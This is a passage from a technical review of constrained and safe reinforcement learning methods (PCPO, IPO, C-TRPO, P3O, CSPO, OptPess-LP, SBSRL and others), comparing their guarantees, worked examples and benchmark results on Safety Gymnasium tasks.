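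The price is that this step has a length of 1.7, well outside the trust region. Yang and colleagues proved the same worst-case bound as CPO's for updates that start from a safe policy. For updates that start from an unsafe one, the bound becomes

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √( 2(δ + v²/(2s)) )·γ·A_max/(1−γ)²

In the example, v²/(2s) is 1.125, so the KL term in the bound is more than three times δ. The further a policy is outside the safe set, the longer the projection is and the less reliable the surrogate that guides it becomes. Both proofs also assume that the set of safe policies is convex, which may not be true for neural networks.

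Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the circle and gather tasks and on two traffic problems. In one, the agent controlled traffic lights and was not supposed to keep any light red for more than 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it steered automated cars through a bottleneck and had to avoid slowing human drivers for more than 10 seconds. Over five runs per task, PCPO violated the constraints 3.5 times less on average than the existing methods and earned about 15% more reward. For the same gain in reward, its violation was 66 times lower than CPO's on Point-Circle and 15 times lower on Point-Gather.

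The choice of δ probably contributed to this gap. All algorithms used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to √δ, so each recovery step was a tenth as long as at the original value. δ does not limit PCPO's projection in this way. The comparison therefore shows that PCPO recovers faster with a very small trust region, but its advantage could be smaller at the usual size.

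The projection based on parameter distance kept to the limit better, but its reward tended to fluctuate. The version based on KL divergence improved reward more steadily, but it depends on a good estimate of H, which is hard to obtain for large policies.

Newer measurements are kinder to CPO than the 2019 benchmark and less favourable to PCPO. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, ran both as baselines for a method of their own, with five runs per task and a cost limit of 25. Their tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark that includes walking robots with a speed limit as well as navigation among hazards. Each cell gives the return and then the cost, both averaged over the last 100 rounds of training with the extreme runs left out:

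| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 |
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 |
| PointGoal (hazards) | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 |

CPO ended within the limit on two of these tasks and 2 to 3 above it on the others. Its largest excess in the study was on CarButton, another navigation task, where its cost was 33.3 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 25.8. These are costs at the end of training, so they don't measure how often either method broke the limit during training. Belouadah and colleagues found that PCPO had lower returns than CPO on all four tasks. PCPO met the limit on Hopper, where CPO exceeded it, but on PointGoal its cost was as high as CPO's.

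## Barriers against the cost limit in IPO and C-TRPO

In CPO, the cost limit affects an update only when the policy is within one step of it. A barrier acts earlier, and its effect strengthens as the policy approaches the limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) adds the barrier to the objective, which changes what the agent maximises. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO) instead adds it to the distance that defines the trust region, which changes only how far an update may go.

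### IPO: a barrier in the objective

An ideal penalty would be zero for every policy within the limit and infinite for every other policy, but a gradient method cannot use a function with such a jump. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, replaced it with a smooth approximation from classical interior-point optimisation:

maximise (PPO's clipped objective) + (1/t) · log( d − J_C(π) )

Here t is a fixed positive setting, not a time step. A larger t makes the barrier flatter at low costs and more abrupt near d. A task with several cost limits gets one logarithm for each. Differentiating the objective gives

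∇(PPO's clipped objective) − [ 1 / ( t(d − J_C) ) ] · ∇J_C

The bracket has the same role as the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method, but it depends only on the current cost and not on past violations, so it has no lag. For d = 25 and t = 20 it takes these values:

| Expected cost | Weight on the cost gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.05 |
| 24.9 | 0.5 |
| 24.99 | 5 |
| 25.1 | undefined |

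At a cost of 25.1, the barrier would be the logarithm of −0.1, which is undefined. The formula for the weight would still return −0.5, and a program that used this value without a check would start rewarding cost.

IPO therefore needs to start from a safe policy, but its own experiments did not always start from one. In Point-Gather, the untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, against a limit of 0.1. The published algorithm has no step for recovering from an unsafe initial policy.

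A safe start is not enough either, because a large step can jump over the barrier. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that log barriers in general require steps small enough never to overcome the barrier's repulsion. LB-SGD meets this condition. According to *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), it keeps policies safe with high probability by combining a safe start with set rules for step sizes and sampling. IPO has no such rules. It takes ordinary gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, and clipping does not bound the change in cost.

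### Bias and noise in IPO

The barrier also moves the optimum. Suppose each extra unit of cost adds one unit of return, so the best safe policy has a cost of exactly 25. IPO stops where the weight on cost reaches 1. With t = 20, this happens at a margin of 0.05, so the final cost is 24.95 and the return is 0.05 below that of the best safe policy. If each unit of cost added λ* units of return instead, the margin would be 1/(tλ*) and the loss in return would still be 1/t.

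Liu and colleagues proved that, with m constraints, IPO's return is at most m/t below that of the best safe policy. At IPO's optimum, the barrier weights λᵢ = 1/(t·marginᵢ) also satisfy the optimality condition of the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian's value there exceeds IPO's return by the sum of λᵢ · marginᵢ, which is m/t because each of the m terms equals 1/t. No safe policy can have a return above the Lagrangian's maximum, so none can beat IPO by more than m/t. This last step assumes that a point with zero gradient is the maximum, which is true for convex problems but not in general for neural networks. The theorem also bounds the loss in PPO's surrogate objective, not in the true return.

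A larger t reduces the bias but leaves less room for error. With t = 1,000, the policy in the example settles at a margin of 0.001. Liu and colleagues found that a larger t led to higher reward, higher cost and slower convergence. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they could find a good value by binary search. But each trial in the search is a training run, and a run with too large a t may break the limit.

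Noise in the cost estimate is a more serious problem. Policy B from the earlier examples has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest. Its true average of 20 is safe and gives a weight of 0.01. If a batch of 20 episodes contains no costly ones, the measured average is 0 and the weight is only 0.002. In about a third of batches, three or more episodes are costly, so the measured average is at least 30, which is above the limit, and the barrier is undefined.

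In the original experiments, IPO averaged higher returns and lower cost than CPO over ten runs on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a two-legged runner with a speed limit, although CPO converged faster. A Lagrangian baseline matched IPO on Point-Gather but varied more during training. IPO can also limit the average cost per step, and it met two limits at once in a test with a second kind of harmful object.

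When Liu and colleagues raised the cost limit in Point-Gather to 1, IPO and CPO both earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. CPO's policy collected about one bomb per episode, more than the untrained policy, while IPO's collected about 0.25. Unlike CPO, IPO has a barrier that penalises cost even far below the limit, so it learned to avoid bombs that brought no reward.

### C-TRPO: a barrier in the trust region

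Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, left the objective alone and changed the trust region. An ordinary trust region can contain unsafe policies, so C-TRPO adds a second term to the KL divergence that defines it:

D_C = average KL + β · D_φ(h, h′)

Here h = d − J_C(π) is the current policy's margin, h′ is the new policy's margin, and β is a positive weight. The new term is a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function φ and one of its tangent lines:

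D_φ(h, h′) = φ(h) − φ(h′) − φ′(h′)(h − h′)

The function φ must become infinitely steep as its argument approaches zero. The paper offers two choices, −log x and x log x. As the new policy approaches the cost limit, the tangent at h′ steepens and the divergence goes to infinity, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies. An agent that started from a safe policy and solved this problem exactly would never exceed the limit.

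C-TRPO's optimum is unbiased because the agent still maximises only return. Near the cost limit, the trust region narrows in the direction that changes cost but keeps its width along the limit, so the agent can keep improving. IPO, by contrast, still puts weight on cost at the end of training, which keeps the policy away from the best safe one.

The agent cannot compute this divergence, since it does not know the new policy's cost. It uses CPO's cost surrogate instead, so that h′ = d − L_C(π′), and it draws the tangent at the current margin:

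D̄_φ = φ(h′) − φ(h) − φ′(h)(h′ − h)

If the predicted cost exceeds the limit, the agent treats the divergence as infinite. Moving the tangent from the new margin to the current one makes a difference at the boundary. For −log x the surrogate is log(h/h′) + h′/h − 1, which still goes to infinity as h′ goes to zero. For x log x it is h′ log(h′/h) + h − h′, which goes to h. The table shows the barrier term for a policy with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25:

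| Predicted new cost | Surrogate, −log x | Surrogate, x log x | Exact form, x log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 24.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 14.7 |
| 24.999 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 37.6 |
| 25 | infinite | 5 | infinite |

Milosevic and colleagues used x log x in their benchmark because it performed better. With this choice, the surrogate at the limit equals the remaining margin. If β = 1 and δ = 0.01, a policy with a margin below 0.01 can step all the way to the limit, and only the cut-off for predicted violations stops it there, as in CPO. The practical difference is probably small because errors in the cost estimate are usually much larger than 0.01, but the surrogate used in the experiments lacks the property that gives the method its guarantee.

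The choice of φ also affects how β is tuned. The −log x term depends only on the ratio of the two margins, but the x log x term doubles if the costs double. With x log x, a β that suits one cost scale may be wrong for another.

### One update, with hysteresis

In each round, C-TRPO collects a batch of episodes and estimates the current cost. If the policy is safe, the agent takes a TRPO step with the new divergence; otherwise it takes a recovery step, as in CPO. After a violation, recovery continues until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, 80% in the experiments. With d = 25, a policy that reaches 25.3 must get down to 20 before the agent pursues reward again. This rule is called hysteresis, after systems that switch on and off at different levels.

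Like TRPO, the safe step uses a quadratic model of the divergence. The barrier adds β φ″(h) g_C g_Cᵀ to the matrix H, and for x log x the factor φ″(h) is 1/h. Inverting the new matrix gives a step in the direction

H⁻¹(g_R − λg_C), with λ = r/(s + h/β)

where r and s are the same products as in CPO's update. As the margin h shrinks, λ approaches r/s, the value at which the step leaves the predicted cost unchanged. The policy then moves parallel to the limit.

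The two-parameter example from CPO shows how early this begins. With β = 1 and the other values as before, the two methods take these steps:

| Current cost | CPO: predicted cost | CPO: change in return | C-TRPO: predicted cost | C-TRPO: change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 19 | +5.0 | 13.8 | +4.1 |
| 22 | 25 | +4.7 | 22.2 | +4.0 |

At a cost of 13, where the limit has no effect on CPO, C-TRPO already gives up part of the possible gain to keep the cost from rising.

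The same formula may explain why the method needs hysteresis. The added matrix term restricts movement away from the limit as much as movement towards it. A policy that has only just returned to the safe set has a tiny margin, so it can hardly change its cost in either direction. Milosevic and colleagues observed that C-TRPO could get stuck at the limit when training began with an unsafe policy. Continuing the recovery until the cost falls to 80% of the limit gives the policy a larger margin, so it can change its cost more freely.

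### What the invariance theorem covers

Milosevic and colleagues proved that the set of safe policies is invariant, meaning that a policy that starts inside it never leaves. The theorem applies to an idealised version of C-TRPO that follows the exact gradient in continuous time, that is, in infinitely small steps. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a parametrisation that can express every policy.

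The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. The return and the cost are linear in these shares, and the safe policies form a convex set with flat sides. The idealised algorithm becomes a gradient flow whose geometry comes from the KL term and the barrier. Because the barrier's slope is infinite at the cost limit, known results on such flows imply that the policy never reaches the limit. Both choices of φ, including x log x, meet this condition, since the theorem concerns the flow and not the finite surrogate. A second theorem shows that the flow converges to the best safe return, without the bias that IPO has.

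The guarantee is much weaker for real updates, which have a finite size and rely on noisy estimates. The paper's worst-case bound on the cost after one update is CPO's bound, except that the barrier's share of the divergence no longer counts towards δ. Most of the slack in CPO's bound therefore remains.

### Cost regret and the C-TRPO benchmark

A method can end training within the limit after exceeding it for most of the run, so Milosevic and colleagues reported cost regret alongside the final cost. Regret grows with the number of updates, so it can only be compared between runs of the same design. It is also the same for one violation of 20 as for twenty violations of 1.

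Noise inflates the measured regret because underestimates of the cost do not cancel overestimates. If a policy's true cost equals the limit and the batch averages have a standard deviation of 5 around it, each update adds about 2 to the total on average. Methods that keep the cost well below the limit avoid this effect.

The benchmark covered four running tasks with a speed limit and four navigation tasks, all from Safety Gymnasium. C-TRPO and nine other methods trained for 10 million steps on each task, with five runs per method.

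One of the rivals, P3O, uses a penalty instead of a barrier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted

κ · max( 0, L_C(π′) − d )

from PPO's objective. The penalty is zero within the limit and rises in a straight line beyond it, so P3O can start from an unsafe policy. It leaves the optimum unchanged if the factor κ is at least λ*, the multiplier of the constraint at the optimum. In the example where a unit of cost earns a unit of return, any κ above 1 puts the optimum at exactly 25. A smaller κ would leave violations profitable. Two other rivals, FOCOPS and CUP, compute an improved policy and then project it, using multipliers similar to those of the Lagrangian method.

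The regret figures below are sums over the four tasks of each kind. The last two columns give the final return and cost on one task of each kind, where the usual cost limit is 25.

| Method | Regret, running | Regret, navigation | HalfCheetah: return / cost | PointGoal: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 1,590 | 12,850 | 2,834 / 20.0 | 20.9 / 29.6 |
| CPO | 6,150 | 13,550 | 2,824 / 23.1 | 20.4 / 28.2 |
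| PCPO | 1,810 | 15,890 | 1,228 / 17.0 | 18.8 / 28.9 |
| P3O | 250 | 15,550 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 5.7 / 17.1 |
| IPO | 8,440 | 18,460 | 2,811 / 27.4 | 6.6 / 25.6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 8,070 | 10,040 | 3,036 / 26.5 | 6.1 / 21.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12,510 | 22,160 | 2,879 / 25.0 | 18.5 / 28.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12,320 | 37,480 | 3,034 / 23.2 | 9.4 / 22.5 |
| FOCOPS | 10,250 | 25,990 | 2,998 / 36.9 | 17.6 / 33.7 |
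| CUP | 13,240 | 43,430 | 2,917 / 40.7 | 22.4 / 45.2 |

Milosevic and colleagues concluded that C-TRPO matched the returns of the leading methods with notably less regret, and that it was safe at the end of training. The results on the four running tasks support this. C-TRPO had about a quarter of CPO's regret, and its returns were within 2% of CPO's on every task. The regret estimate is rough because two thirds of C-TRPO's regret came from the Hopper task, where the confidence interval runs from about 250 to 2,070.

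On the navigation tasks, however, C-TRPO's regret was only 5% below CPO's, and its final cost exceeded 25 on three of the four tasks, reaching 36.8 on CarButton. The claim of final safety holds for the average over all eight tasks, which the running tasks lower. C-TRPO probably did worse on navigation because costs there are harder to predict. It relies on the same cost estimates as CPO, and errors in those estimates put the barrier in the wrong place.

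P3O almost eliminated regret on the running tasks without losing much return. In navigation, it often stayed far below the cost limit and had low returns, such as 0.9 on RacecarCircle, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO. The Lagrangian methods, FOCOPS and CUP had high regret on the running tasks. The PID Lagrangian had the lowest regret in navigation, but also some of the lowest returns. IPO had more regret than CPO on both kinds of task, which contradicts the 2019 comparison that favoured IPO.

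A separate experiment tested whether hysteresis alone explained C-TRPO's advantage. Hysteresis reduced regret for both CPO and C-TRPO, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, so the barrier contributed too. On the Ant task, C-TRPO's regret rose with the size of random errors added to its cost critic. Raising β above 1 made the updates more cautious but reduced return.

### IP3O: a softer penalty

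Several later methods drop the strict barrier to handle unsafe policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) approximates C-TRPO's update with PPO and a penalty like P3O's, and allows violations during training. IP3O and CSPO change the penalty.

P3O's penalty has a kink at the limit. Just above it the cost gradient has its full weight κ, and just below it has none, so a policy near the limit receives abruptly changing updates. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smoothed the kink. With x = L_C(π′) − d for the predicted violation, IP3O's penalty is κ times

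x if x ≥ 0, and a(exp(x/a) − 1) if x < 0

Below the limit the penalty is negative, so it works as a bonus for staying safe. The weight on the cost gradient shrinks as the margin grows, at a rate set by a. With a = 0.5, it is 37% of its full value at a margin of 0.5, 14% at a margin of 1, and near zero at a margin of 5. Unlike IPO's barrier, the function is defined on both sides of the limit. IPO's weight is positive at every cost below the limit, so when Hazra and colleagues describe IPO and P3O as penalising a policy only after a violation, they are right about P3O but not about IPO.

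The bonus brings back a bias. Hazra and colleagues state in a theorem that their penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least λ*, but the example with one unit of return per unit of cost contradicts this. With κ = 20, as in their experiments, and a = 0.5, the agent does best where 20 · exp(−margin/0.5) = 1, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a cost of 23.5 instead of the limit of 25. A second theorem in the same paper allows for an error proportional to a.

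In the IP3O experiments, the setting a controlled the balance between reward and safety. It was set to 0.5 for running tasks, 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium navigation and 1.0 for Bullet Safety Gym. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the running tasks and Bullet Safety Gym. In navigation, its violations were slightly above those of the best method, and it often exceeded the cost limit. IPO and P3O earned less reward than IP3O on the running tasks, while IPO earned more in navigation but exceeded the limit. The comparison did not include C-TRPO.

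### CSPO: a correction scaled to the slope

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the Lagrangian multiplier and adds a second, immediate correction during violations. The total weight on the cost gradient is

λ + f · max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²

where g is the predicted violation, ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and f a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the shortest step that would return the policy to the limit if the cost were linear. That step has length g/‖∇g‖, and CSPO aims for a fraction f of it.

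Dividing by the squared gradient makes the reduction in cost independent of how steeply the cost changes. Suppose the policy is 5 over the limit and f = 0.3. If the cost gradient is (10, 0), the correction is a step of (−0.15, 0). If the gradient is (2, 0), the step is (−0.75, 0). Both steps lower the cost by 1.5, or 30% of the violation. A fixed multiplier would lower it 25 times as much in the steeper case, and could overshoot. The correction is zero within the limit, so it doesn't change the constrained optimum, but it also doesn't prevent violations.

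Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with both barrier methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each cell gives the return and then the cost at the end of training, with a limit of 25:

| Task | CSPO | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,124 / 26.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,270 / 30.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 2,749 / 15.3 | 1,826 / 23.8 |
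| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 |
| Swimmer | 91 / 4.8 | 68 / 16.5 | 45 / 25.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 |

CSPO met the cost limit on every task and earned more reward than C-TRPO on all but HalfCheetah. It used f = 0.85 for the first five tasks and f = 0.3 for the navigation tasks, so it had some tuning. C-TRPO met the limit on all the locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, the same pattern as in its own benchmark.

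IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Its returns also differ widely between the two studies, although both used 10 million steps and five runs. On PointGoal it earned 6.6 in the C-TRPO benchmark and 23.4 here, and on Hopper it earned 1,535 in the benchmark and 186 here. C-TRPO's returns on the same two tasks differed by less than 10%. IPO probably depends heavily on its settings, especially t, so any single comparison with it is weak evidence.

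All of these methods limit only the expected cost. A later method, SDPO, applies a barrier to measures of risk instead.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long violations lasted, but they compared CSPO only with Lagrangian and related methods. On PointGoal, CSPO returned to the limit after an average of 3.1 rounds of training, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and had 66 violations to PPO-Lagrangian's 112. On Ant, CSPO recovered in 5.2 rounds and PPO-Lagrangian in 14.0, but both had about 122 violations.

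## Learning with no violations from a known safe policy

The proofs behind CPO and C-TRPO assume that the agent knows its costs exactly, and C-TRPO's invariance theorem also assumes infinitely small updates. Other work proves that an agent can learn from a finite number of noisy episodes and, with high probability, never run a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The agent must start with a known safe policy, and it can run a new policy only once it can show that the policy is safe.

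### A safe start and an upper bound on cost

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot certify any policy as safe, because its first action might be costly. The proofs therefore start from a known policy whose expected cost, c₀, is strictly below d. Slater's condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation, requires only that such a policy exists. To learn without violations, the agent must also know which policy it is.

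The safe policy's cost, c₀, has to be strictly below the limit, d, because the agent needs the difference, d − c₀, known as the slack, to explore. Suppose d = 10 and an episode has 20 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, so an untried policy could cost 20. If the safe policy costs 4, the agent can toss a weighted coin before each episode and run the untried policy 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 4 = 10. If the safe policy costs 9, the agent can run the untried policy only 9% of the time. If it costs exactly 10, the agent can never try another policy.

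As data come in, the agent keeps confidence intervals for the cost of each action in each state and for the probabilities of the next state. It estimates cost pessimistically, assuming the worst values the intervals allow, and reward optimistically, assuming the best. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose upper cost bound is at most d. Rarely tried actions have the widest intervals, so optimism makes them look the most promising. Without optimism, the agent might settle for the first decent safe policy and never collect the data it needs to certify a better one.

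If a candidate policy has an estimated cost of 8 ± 3, its upper bound is 11, which is over the limit of 10, so the agent does not run it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it to 1.5. The upper bound is then 9.5 and the agent may run the candidate. The extra data can come from any policy that takes the same actions in the same states. In the meantime, the agent could use the coin to choose between the candidate and a safe policy with a cost of 4. It could then run the candidate in six episodes out of seven, because 6/7 × 11 + 1/7 × 4 = 10.

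### OptPess-LP and the price of a small slack

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this scheme into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It applies to tabular tasks, which have a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|. For an action that the agent has taken n times in a given state and at a given step of the episode, it raises the average observed cost by

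(1 + T|S|) · √(Z/n), with Z = log( 16|S|²|A|TK/p )

T is the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes and p the permitted probability of failure. The 1 in the first bracket covers the error in the cost itself. The term T|S| covers the error in the transition probabilities, because each of the |S| next-state probabilities may be wrong and each next state could lead to a further cost of up to T. If all the confidence intervals hold, this margin ensures that the estimated cost of every policy is at least its true cost.

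The failure probability p applies to the whole run, so it doesn't add up from one update to the next. Lowering p also has little effect on the margins. In a 20-step task with 10 states, 4 actions and 100 million episodes, cutting p from 5% to 0.05% widens them by about 7%.

The margins are very large, however. At first even the safe policy has an upper bound above d, so the agent repeats this policy until the bound falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. In the 20-step task with c₀ = 4 and d = 10, reaching the midpoint of 7 takes at least 60 million episodes. The paper's main text contains no experiments, and its contribution is to show that learning without violations is possible and what it requires.

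The usual measure of that cost is reward regret, the total return that the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. The agent loses return because the best safe policy may have a cost close to d, so its upper bound is over the limit until the margin is very small. Until then, the agent can only count on a mixture of this policy and the known safe one. The table shows how much of the best policy the mixture can contain if that policy costs exactly 10 and the safe policy's upper bound is at the midpoint:

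| Data | Margin on the best policy | Share if c₀ = 4 | Share if c₀ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 | 50% | 14% |
| 4× | 1.5 | 67% | 25% |
| 16× | 0.75 | 80% | 40% |

For small margins, the missing share is about twice the margin divided by the slack. Margins shrink roughly as 1/√k after k episodes, so the losses add up to something proportional to √K/(d − c₀). The theorem has the same form. With probability at least 1 − p, OptPess-LP never exceeds the limit, and its reward regret is at most of the order of

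[ T³/(d − c₀) ] · √( |S|³|A|K )

apart from logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. A safe policy that costs 9 instead of 4 therefore makes the leading term six times as large. Earlier algorithms had regret of order √K without the slack in the formula, but their total violation also grew as √K, so a hundred times as many episodes could bring ten times as much violation.

Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows the cost c₀ of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm, a Lagrangian method, tightens the limit at the start and then reduces the tightening roughly as 1/√k. Its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. Bounding this total is a weaker guarantee than bounding cost regret, because episodes below the limit offset those above it.

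### Zero violations with several objectives

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to agents with several rewards, such as speed and low energy use. The aim is a safe policy that no other safe policy beats on one reward without doing worse on another. The user gives each reward a weight. For each reward, the algorithm, CSTRL, multiplies the weight by the gap between the current return and the best return any safe policy can achieve. It then minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted gap.

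The best achievable returns are unknown at the start, so CSTRL trains an auxiliary policy for each reward alongside the main policy. All the policies run in the real environment and must stay within the cost limits. With two rewards, each round of learning takes three episodes.

Each update has two stages. The agent first improves its candidate policy under an optimistic view of both reward and cost, which keeps the best safe policies within reach. It then computes the candidate's upper cost bound, U. If U is above d, the agent runs the known safe policy with probability

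(U − d)/(U − c₀)

and the candidate otherwise. This is the weighted coin from the earlier example, and with several cost limits the agent uses the largest of these probabilities.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy the agent executes is safe, where "policy" means the combination of coin and candidate. In the example with T = 20, d = 10 and c₀ = 4, the agent begins training with a 37.5% chance of choosing all its actions uniformly at random for a whole episode. If random actions actually cost 20, the average over the coin is 10 and the theorem holds, but an episode of random actions has twice the permitted cost. CSTRL can also limit the cost at a single time step, but that limit also applies to the expected cost, so there is no guarantee for any individual episode or state.

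A small slack is more expensive here than in OptPess-LP. For a limit on the total cost of an episode, the bound on the distance from the best safe solution is proportional to

[ T²/(d − c₀)² ] · (1/√K)

If the slack falls from 6 to 1, the agent needs about 1,300 times as many episodes for the same bound, while OptPess-LP needs 36 times as many for the same bound on its average regret. Both figures come from upper bounds, so part of the difference may be due to the proofs.

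Li and colleagues also considered agents with less prior knowledge. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it repeats the policy until it has measured the slack well enough, still without violations. With one cost limit, a million episodes and p = 5%, the 20-step example needs at most about 1,600 of these preliminary episodes for a slack of 6, and 58,000 for a slack of 1. If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, it must search for one and may exceed the limit during the search. The total violation, with no offset for safe episodes, is bounded by a constant. After the search, every policy is safe in the same sense as before.

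Another variant explores before the user has chosen any weights. It rewards the agent for visiting states and actions with wide confidence intervals, and can later compute a safe policy for any weights without running another episode. All these results are for tabular tasks, and the paper reports no experiments.

### Continuous dynamics and a growing safe set

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent cannot count visits to each state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with an error band that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. Here the unknown function is the dynamics, which map the current state and action to the next state, apart from random noise.

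The SBSRL algorithm starts from a prior model, such as a simulator, and a known bound on how far the true dynamics can differ from it. It also needs at least one policy whose cost is at most d − Δ, for some positive Δ, under all dynamics the bound allows. This condition plays the same role as the known safe policy in the tabular algorithms.

A pessimistic agent would compute each policy's cost under the worst dynamics within the error bands, but that problem is generally intractable. SBSRL draws M complete models of the dynamics at random from the prior and simulates the policy in each. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in all M models is then safe in that one, and almost safe in reality. To cover the remaining difference, the agent lowers the limit by

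ζ · √D · T² · C_max/σ

where D is the number of state variables, C_max the largest cost of a step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After each episode, the agent moves any part of a sampled model that lies outside the new error band to the edge of the band. The models agree more and more as a result, and more policies pass the test in all of them.

Among the policies that pass, the agent considers only those expected to encounter uncertainty above a threshold along their path, so that the agent learns something from every episode. It then picks the one with the highest predicted return. If the policy with the highest predicted return among all those that pass already meets the threshold, the agent does no extra exploration. Training ends when no safe policy meets the threshold.

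The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2p, every policy used during training and the final policy have an expected cost of at most d. The second states that training ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy whose return is close to that of the best policy the agent could have reached safely.

A policy can be "reached safely" if a continuous path connects it to the initial safe policies and every policy on the path has a true cost below d by slightly more than the estimation error. The agent certifies every such policy by the end of training. To see why, suppose training has ended and the certified set stops partway along such a path. A policy just outside the set is almost identical to one just inside. The uncertainty about the inside policy is small once training has ended, so by continuity it is small for the outside policy too. The sampled models therefore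 predict the outside policy's cost almost correctly. Since its true cost is below d by more than the error, it passes the test, which contradicts the assumption that it was outside the set.

The agent may never find a good policy without such a path. Suppose a car cannot stop but can pass an obstacle on either side, and every policy in between hits it. An agent that starts with policies that pass on the left may never learn to pass on the right, even if that is faster.

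The theorem requires roughly ln(1/p) · exp(D·G) sampled models, which limits how far it scales. Here D is the number of state variables, and G depends on how wrong the prior model may be and how small ζ is. With G = 4 and p = 5%, two state variables require about 9,000 models and four require about 27 million. ζ also has to be tiny. In an episode of 100 steps with costs of up to 1, noise of 0.1 and two state variables, lowering the limit by only 1 requires a ζ of 0.000007.

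Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian process experiments and replaced the strict constraints with fixed penalties. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, though the safety they observed is evidence for the approach. In two simulated tasks, the agent had to swing up a pendulum, with a cost on its speed, or a pole on a cart, with a cost on the cart's distance from the centre. In five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best return. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

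In a comparison of sampling methods, a variant that drew new models after each update exceeded the cart task's limit of 1.5 by 0.006 on average. Each measurement used only five test episodes, so an excess this small may be noise.

The largest test used a real remote-controlled race car driving around an obstacle made of tyres. The agent received 45 numbers as its observation and chose 60 actions a second. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the agent started from a policy trained on recorded drives. In three runs, the agent improved on that policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average had higher collision costs. No theorem covers the neural version. Where the theorem applies, it limits the expected cost, and the paper states that single episodes may exceed d.

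### SafeAdapt: a safe region of network parameters

A guarantee for every state is possible if someone can list the dangerous actions in advance. When an agent that has learned one task safely continues training on another, the new training can overwrite the safe behaviour. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) finds a region of network parameters in which every policy is safe on the first task, and keeps all later updates inside it.

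The method needs each action in each state to be labelled safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. An engineer can often write a rule that assigns these labels, such as "never step towards an adjacent hole", without knowing the full dynamics. The labels matter only in states with at least one unsafe action, and each of these states must also have a safe action.

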